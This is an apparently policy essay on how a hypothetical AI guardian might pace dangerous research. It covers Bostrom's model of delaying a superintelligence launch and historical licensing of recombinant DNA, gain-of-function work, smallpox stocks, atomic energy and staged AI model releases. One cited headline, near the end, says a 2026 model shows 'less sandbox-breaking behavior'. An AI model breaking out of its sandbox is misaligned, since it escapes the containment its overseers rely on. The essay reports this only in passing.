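Limits on research and limits on release don't have to rise at the same speed. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the necessary capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

His simplest model of delay weighs the risk of launching too early against the deaths that happen while people wait. Let p₀ be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces this risk by a fraction g each year. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best waiting time is

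t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

unless this is negative, in which case people should launch at once. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research reduces it by 90 per cent a year, the delay falls to 1.7 years, because the job is soon done. If research reduces it by only 1 per cent a year, the model favours launching at once, since people would die waiting for very little extra safety. The longest delays come from progress that is slow but still worth having.

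Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change. He expects a "safety windfall" when the system exists and researchers can study it directly instead of studying its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk nearly in half, while the next five would remove less than a quarter of what was left. The best pause in this scenario is therefore short, as Bostrom's results show:

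| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years |

The windfall is also a reason to develop the system quickly before pausing. In another scenario, the system would normally take ten years to develop and the starting risk is 20 per cent. If people could develop it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

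A guardian could apply the same idea to other technologies by letting research move quickly in a sandbox and moving more slowly toward release. This makes sense if people learn much more from the finished technology than from its predecessors, and if it is safe to keep. A new material might meet both conditions, but an engineered virus would be dangerous as soon as it existed, so the guardian should also be slow to let anyone make it.

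Longer pauses than Bostrom recommends might make sense under a guardian that had cured most diseases and removed most other dangers, because much of his case for haste is that people are dying anyway. In the scenario with the short pauses, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine had already reduced the death rate to 1/1,400 a year.

A guardian could also raise limits too slowly. Bostrom notes that a pause may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. He finds indefinite delay more worrying with a single dominant actor, such as a guardian, than with a leading company, whose pause ends when its rivals catch up. He also warns that related technology may keep improving during a pause, so that progress jumps suddenly when the pause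 ends. If a guardian held one limit down for decades while related technology advanced, even a small increase might allow far more than the guardian intended.

### Whose interests, and whose consent?

Bostrom explicitly bases both his waiting times and his limits on acceptable risk only on the interests of people who already exist. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also cites his 2003 work, which showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile, provided they reduce existential risk.

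Häggström objects that the disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for haste and then, if challenged, claim he was only exploring one point of view. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other for a future that may never come. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant replied that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since they give little weight to future generations or to people in other countries. That may be true, but a guardian ought to do better than governments do.

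Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper measures how long and how well people would live, and mostly ignores what else they want. Häggström cares about future generations, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people alive now. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A commenter on the paper made a similar point about Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, objecting that a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's preferences.

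Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. The complaint holds whether or not one counts future people, because a plan that would lengthen people's lives on average is still a gamble with lives that belong to them. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, but he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a total ban.

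A guardian could apply that standard whenever raising a limit would put everyone at risk, and raise other limits without a vote. It would have to explain the risk to voters without revealing how to cause the disaster, so they would have to rely on its estimate. A healthy majority might also keep voting to wait while a sick minority died, a conflict of interest that Bostrom's paper describes.

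## What happened when governments licensed dangerous research?

No government has had an AI guardian to run its laboratories, but several have tried to keep dangerous research going under conditions. These schemes ran into trouble because officials did not know how dangerous the work was, people inside the scheme gained from bending its rules, or governments could not agree on what they wanted. A more capable supervisor would help officials judge the danger, but it might do little about the incentives or the disagreements. How much a guardian would have helped therefore depends on which problem did the most damage.

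### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and copy it there. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give the bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonized people.

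In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists appear to have kept to it.

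In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment that matched its estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. They had very little new safety data. They agreed to this first loosening largely because of a proposal for biological containment, which meant engineering bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, though nobody had built such bacteria yet.

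The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the idea into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment started with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and went up to weakened strains that had passed tests in animals. An experiment with monkey DNA needed more containment than one with frog DNA, because monkey DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The guidelines still banned several kinds of work, including cloning genes for powerful toxins.

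NIH then relaxed the guidelines in three main steps:

| Date | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempted some experiments and lowered containment for many others | Expert reviews of K-12 in 1977 and of cloned virus DNA in 1978 |
| January 1980 | Moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of containment | Experiments in which mice received bacteria carrying virus DNA |
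| April 1982 | Replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case approval | Several years of work without a known illness |

At the 1977 review in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that inserted DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Decades in laboratories had left the strain bad at colonizing the gut, and a successful pathogen needs many traits that work together. The next year, virologists at Ascot, England, concluded that a virus's DNA inside K-12 was probably less dangerous than the virus itself.

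The most direct test came from an NIH team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. Polyoma virus infects mice very easily, so even a small danger should show up. The team put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and found no infections. Some other constructs, with two copies of the viral DNA end to end, did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus does. Critics replied that cloning could therefore give a virus a new route into an animal.

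The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that officials drew broader conclusions than the evidence supported. The experts at Falmouth had largely agreed that K-12 would not start an epidemic. They were less sure about harm to individual laboratory workers, or about the inserted DNA passing to hardier bacteria, and officials gradually dropped those worries from their case for relaxing the rules. Wright also thinks commercial interest and scientific competition pushed officials to loosen the rules. She is probably right that these pressures affected how quickly the rules changed. But later experience supports the officials' conclusion, since scientists have done an enormous amount of this work without the disasters that people feared in 1974.

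Competition strained the rules while they were strict. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and started again. *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Stephen Hall's history of the race for human insulin, describes how Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England because the rules required P4 containment for the human gene. There, contamination led the team to clone rat insulin by mistake. The winning team built its gene from chemicals, so it faced much lighter rules, and the United States approved the resulting insulin in 1982.

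Part of the original moratorium survives as an approval requirement. Scientists at NIH-funded institutions still need the NIH director's approval before they deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The requirement makes sense because recognising the danger of drug-resistant bacteria never required guesswork about a new technique.

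In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the half-century-old guidelines with rules based more on the hazard and less on the technique. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from genetically altered material to all biohazards, including natural germs, toxins and prions, while easing requirements for low-risk work. The rules would also cover privately funded projects at any institution that takes NIH money. Institutions now register their safety committees and update the list every year. Under the draft, they would need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

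The original regime's main weakness was ignorance of the risks, and research removed much of that ignorance. Scientists could test whether the feared hazard was real at little risk, using a mouse virus and a weakened bacterium. An AI guardian might have reached the answer in months, and it could have run the polyoma experiment before writing a full set of rules. NIH wrote its rules first and waited about three years for the result.

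### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The controversy is about the small part of it that could make a germ more dangerous to people. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu until it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people, so the work suggested which mutations health officials should look for in nature. It also produced a virus that might be able to start a pandemic.

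In October 2014 the United States government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The ferret studies were one reason. Another was a run of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent colleagues live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. NIH found that the pause affected 21 projects but later let ten of them go ahead, as Donald McNeil reported in the *New York Times* in 2017.

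The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, introduced a review framework. An agency that wanted to fund research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen had to send the proposal to a panel drawn from across the department. The panel, whose advice did not bind the agency, applied eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to show it could work safely, and there could be no safer method that worked as well.

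By September 2022, nearly five years later, the panel had reviewed three proposals, all involving influenza. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and the panel let them continue in 2018. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but the researchers then revised it to use methods that did not need an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded that version. The scientists pursued the same question without the dangerous method, which is what a licence is supposed to achieve.

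There were only three reviews, perhaps because hardly anyone proposed such experiments or because agencies failed to refer some of them. The framework also excluded natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development, which removed a lot of work from its scope. GAO found that the department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funding agencies could interpret it differently and nobody could be sure that they had referred every proposal they should have.

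The funding agencies also had a conflict of interest, since the people who found a project scientifically exciting decided whether to send it for further review. GAO asked for a clearer standard and more openness about the reviews. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department had still not acted on those recommendations by December 2025.

Stricter US rules issued in 2024 were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order that told officials to revise or replace those rules within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accuses the Biden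 administration of allowing the research with too little oversight. NIH began suspending projects in June.

The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a policy against new pandemics. The contrast with the three earlier reviews comes mostly from the broader definition, which covers many projects that a narrow one would never have sent to the panel.

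The replacement arrived more than ten months late. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
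- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. The old panel could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it, but the new body recommends funding only after checking that the work does not count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The required safety plan must change the experiment until it falls outside that definition. Work that stays inside the definition could once be licensed but is now close to frozen.

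How strict the policy is in practice depends on how officials read it. A footnote tells them to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, which could let some work through. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy might prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to scare people away from infectious-disease research in general. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also reports fears that the country will be less prepared for the next outbreak.

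The penalties may also lead cautious biologists to choose other subjects. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize what they have made, they can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more. The prohibition does not cover privately funded research, which the government says it cannot stop without new legislation. It also permits purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

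The policy gave officials until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The suspensions from 2025 stay in force until the guidance and the review system exist. So as of late 2026, researchers know what the government wants to ban, but many don't yet know whether the ban would cover their own work.

The regime has paused, loosened and tightened again, and no decisive experiment explains the changes. For its 2026 report, GAO interviewed eight experts. Seven thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven also said it could pose safety and security risks. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research. Some of it treated COVID-19 as a possible case, and one expert considered that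 case proved.

As with recombinant DNA, nobody knows exactly how dangerous this research is, but here it is harder to find out. Rowe and Martin could check whether a harmless-looking bacterium was really harmless. The flu experiments are worrying because they succeeded in producing a virus that spreads between ferrets, and nobody can test on people whether it would cause a pandemic. A guardian might be able to predict whether it would, and could tell the government whether a project would ever lead to a vaccine. Politics would still shape the policy, because people who believe that this research killed millions will not easily agree on how much risk to accept with people who believe that it never hurt anyone. Many people on both sides would also doubt a guardian that disagreed with them.

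### Smallpox

Smallpox is the closest real example of a lasting sandbox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The next year the virus infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. She died, and the head of the laboratory killed himself. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and pressed the dozens of laboratories that held the virus to destroy it or hand it over. Since 1984 WHO has allowed only two collections, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. The Russian collection was first kept at an institute in Moscow and is now at Vector, a centre in Siberia.

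WHO's advisers wanted those stocks destroyed too. They first recommended the end of 1993, by which time scientists were supposed to have sequenced the virus's genome. The date slipped to 1995 and then to June 1999. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for more research until no later than 2002. In 2002 it dropped the deadline and let them continue until the research had achieved its goals. It discussed the stocks again in 2007, 2011, 2014 and 2019 without setting a new date.

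Since 1999 an international committee has advised WHO on which research needs live smallpox virus, and scientists at the two repositories submit their projects for its approval. WHO inspects both laboratories for safety, usually every two years. Its rules also bar any other laboratory from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, and bar anyone from inserting smallpox genes into related viruses. These controls are much stricter than the gain-of-function framework ever was, because they cover who may have the virus as well as what they may do with it.

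The programme had a plausible purpose. In 1999 the American Institute of Medicine concluded, in *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus*, that the strongest reason to keep variola, the smallpox virus, was to develop antiviral drugs. The United States approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018, a safer vaccine called Jynneos in 2019, and a second drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. Health workers gave Jynneos to many people in 2022, when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world.

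Research on live smallpox virus accounts for only part of this progress. Scientists used the virus to confirm that the drugs work against it in the laboratory and that vaccinated people make antibodies against it. But the main evidence that tecovirimat works came from monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox, because researchers cannot deliberately infect people with smallpox. That evidence may be weaker than it looked, since in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reported in 2024, tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients' sores faster than a placebo.

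Control over who could hold the smallpox virus became much tighter, but the limit on how long they could hold it practically vanished. Donald Henderson, who had led WHO's eradication campaign, thought the virus should have been destroyed long ago. But scientists could always name another worthwhile study, and the two laboratories had every reason to do so, since the research justified keeping the virus. Reviewers who ask whether any useful research remains will nearly always find some. The World Health Assembly would have done better to ask whether the next result was worth another year of risk.

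Distrust made it even harder to agree to destroy the smallpox stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon while it hosted one of the two official collections. If he was right, one of the two custodians was breaking the most important rule. After that, American officials could hardly be sure that Russia would destroy everything, or that no one else had kept a secret supply.

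No one knew where all the smallpox virus was, either. In 2014, as GAO recounts, scientists found vials of live virus in a cold room at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory. The vials had sat there for decades, outside the two repositories. Then in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. If someone could build smallpox the same way, destroying the last vial would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. The 2026 American policy denies federal funding for rebuilding smallpox, but other countries and private funders would have to make their own rules.

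A guardian that could search every freezer would find any hidden stocks of smallpox. It might also develop the drugs without growing the virus. That would remove the best scientific reason for keeping the virus, and much of the military one. It would help less if a government wanted smallpox as a weapon and was using research as an excuse. The guardian would then need the power to take the virus away as well as find it.

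### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In March 1946, less than eight months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* concluded that a supervisor could never keep up with dangerous research unless it did the research itself. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that produced the report. Most of the ideas came from its board of consultants, under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, and especially from Robert Oppenheimer.

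The consultants thought a ban on bombs would fail if each country ran its own atomic industry and inspectors checked for violations. The same mines and plants could supply a power station or a weapon, so inspectors would have to work out a country's intentions from activities that looked innocent. Countries would suspect their rivals of cheating, even if none was, and would keep racing for uranium and expertise in case the agreement broke down.

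They also worried that inspection jobs would go to weaker scientists, because good ones would not want to spend their careers catching other people out. Those inspectors would know older methods and might not recognize a new one. An organization that developed atomic energy itself would attract better people and learn about new dangers early, because it would be discovering them.

The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. It would license others to do anything it considered safe, such as running small research reactors and using radioactive materials in medicine. As knowledge advanced, the Authority could change which activities it licensed and which it kept for itself. It would have acted like a guardian, doing the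 dangerous research itself and keeping a research ceiling for everyone else.

This would have made cheating easier to see, because under the Authority any national plant for enriching uranium would be a violation, whatever its owners meant to do with it. Under a system of inspection, the plant's legality might depend on their intent. The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants around the world, so that no country could seize enough of them to gain a decisive lead.

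The licensing half had a technical flaw. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes, which would leave the fuel usable in reactors but make it very hard to turn into bombs. That could work for uranium, but denatured plutonium could still be used in a bomb. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium. An Authority that had licensed large plutonium reactors as safe would have been distributing material usable in bombs. It might have discovered the mistake sooner than inspectors would, which was the report's argument for letting it do research.

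The plan was never tried. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered that countries should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Only the United States had any at the time, and it refused to give them up before the controls worked. In July it tested two more in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without them, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

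The proposal never became a treaty, so there is no record of its controls loosening or tightening. The world later adopted the arrangement the consultants had rejected, in which countries run their own plants and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site whose declared facilities they had visited regularly. Member states responded by giving them wider powers. The Iraqi case supports the report's warning about inspection, though perhaps less strongly than the consultants would have expected. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people predicted, partly because of inspection, but also because of alliances and the difficulty of making the material.

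A guardian could carry out the technical part of the plan very well. It would know the field better than anyone it supervised, and it would not lose its best scientists to more interesting jobs. But the consultants never expected expertise to persuade Stalin to accept an authority in which the United States and its friends would have most of the votes. A guardian with enough power could act without his consent, but only by overriding the objection that ended the plan. Governments that still held that objection would regard every licence as an order from a foreign power.

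## What happened when finished results were withheld or released in stages?

Governments and companies have withheld finished results, and economists have measured the resulting losses in two cases. AI companies now restrict access to some of their strongest models in a similar way, but nobody has yet measured the losses from these restrictions.

### Wartime patents

In July 1940, as the United States prepared for war, Congress gave the patent office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors could not appeal. The office stopped processing their applications, and an inventor who disclosed the invention could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing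 Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used the records to study how the secrecy affected later invention.

The rules made secrecy easier to impose than to lift. Four agencies reviewed the applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, but all four had to agree before the office withdrew it, and officials tended to leave orders in force to be safe. When the war ended, the government reversed the default, so that every order would lapse on 30 November 1945 unless an agency asked for an exception. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions, though this was partly because peace had removed much of the reason for secrecy. In 1951 Congress set a similar default for peacetime, limiting secrecy orders to a year unless an agency renewed them, and gave inventors a right of appeal. A guardian's refusals would need the same kind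 of regular review.

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Instead he used the fact that most of the orders ended together. An invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. In simplified form, he calculated

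(S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀)

where S is the share of secret patents from a given year that later patents cited, and N is the same share for other patents in the same field. If secrecy did no harm, and officials chose inventions in the same way throughout the war, the result should be about zero.

For firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Inventions that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. Neither did firms' citations of their own patents, which makes sense because a firm always knew its own secrets.

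The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited the long-secret patents about as often as the others. Gross concludes that secrecy led to a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, but people did not permanently forget the ideas.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from the other patents.

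Firms with contracts with the war research programme showed no detectable loss of follow-on invention. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with other trusted firms, and they had the government as a customer. This is encouraging for a guardian using a sandbox, since it suggests that people can keep building on one another's secrets if they are allowed to see them. But the contractors differed from other firms in other ways, so sharing may not be the whole explanation.

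To test whether the orders kept technology from the enemy, Gross traced about 1,100 new words from wartime patent titles, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, through other patents and Google's scanned books. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the others. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high, as one would expect if the orders had kept important ideas out of print.

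That is good evidence that the secrets stayed out of public view, but much weaker evidence that spies didn't obtain them, since spies do not publish what they steal. Gross leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government guarded much more closely, and Soviet agents obtained many of that project's secrets anyway. His results could reassure a guardian worried about amateurs, but not one worried about a hostile government.

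### Genes behind a contract

In the second case, a private company restricted its results to make money, not because anyone thought they were dangerous. In 2001 Celera disclosed a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Celera's restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which happened by 2003.

The terms were fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it, and some drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Everybody knew the same data would soon be free.

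Even so, Williams (2010) estimates in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene, compared with 2.1 per gene for others sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Taken at face value, these differences amount to about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing tests.

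That simple comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the public project had targeted genes with known medical importance first. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time. She found that papers about it increased in the first year after the restriction ended and that the number stayed higher, which suggests that scientists had not merely been saving up papers. She then compared the Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which group they would fall into. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but known links to a disease or other trait remained less common among the genes freed in 2003. Her results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction.

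Research on the late genes was delayed by a year but did not stagnate, and it eventually moved at the same speed as research on the others. But if two years of mild restrictions measurably set research back, a guardian should expect withholding a result completely to set it back further. Celera may also have brought some discoveries forward by racing the public project, and Williams does not try to calculate the net effect.

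Restrictions on who may profit from knowledge do not always cause this harm. A later paper, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on subsequent research and investment. This may be because a patent makes the sequence it claims public, whereas Celera limited how people could use and share its data. If so, a guardian would do less damage by publishing a discovery and restricting certain uses than by restricting the knowledge itself. That would work only for discoveries whose dangerous uses it could police.

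### GPT-2, released in four sizes

AI companies began experimenting with staged release in 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. According to the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it published the smallest version in February and held back the larger ones. A version with 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, followed in May. The full version had 1.5 billion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the whole process took nine months, during which OpenAI and outside researchers studied possible harms.

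The decision was controversial. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite a critic who thought withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI eventually released everything, partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. Critics could say that the model had been harmless all along, and OpenAI's defenders could say that caution had worked, since the evidence fits either view.

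A stage can also end earlier than planned. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers, and planned to publish the model itself later. Someone leaked the model 12 days after this access began.

### The restricted models of 2026

GPT-2 is primitive compared with the models that companies restricted in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April but did not offer it to the public. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Maintainers could use such a model to repair the software, but criminals could use it to break in.

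Anthropic gave access to its Claude Mythos preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use it for defensive work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits towards the cost. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organizations. The aim was to let defenders fix their systems before attackers had an equally good tool.

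In June Anthropic changed its approach and released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of them and went only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic followed the same pattern in September, making Fable 5.1 generally available and releasing Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

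OpenAI made a similar distinction that month with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Subscribers could use Astra, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a separate programme. By November it had a model called GPT-6 Cyber that could find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

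Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its own restrictions. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model under different safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| 2026 | General access | Restricted access |
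|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview, for defenders of important software |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for selected partners |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners |
| September | GPT-6 Astra without advanced cyber help | Astra's full cyber capabilities, for a small group of testers |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations that apply |

The restricted version comes with conditions, much like a research licence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Large customers outside the verification programmes can use the model only through a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs, so they cannot ask it for whatever they like.

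For everyone else, Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. A weaker Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist with a harmless question may get a worse answer because her subject resembles a dangerous one. Anthropic has tried to make this happen less often. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks were false alarms. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, since a filter that missed more dangerous requests would also block less.

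Companies can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. In 2026, Anthropic pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Users kept what they had already learned or made with the models, but they couldn't keep using them once they were withdrawn.

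It is harder to say how much the head start helped defenders. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. Repairs made with one model are therefore useful, but the next model finds flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need a new head start with each model.

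The restricted models also do not stay ahead for long, even of the same company's other models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which it recommends for everyday work, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's published results, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 per cent of a set of known software flaws, against 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. It also did better at designing proteins. Restricting Mythos would achieve little if Anthropic did not also put safeguards on its ordinary models.

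### How soon others catch up

No company can put safeguards on its rivals' models. Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, but users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

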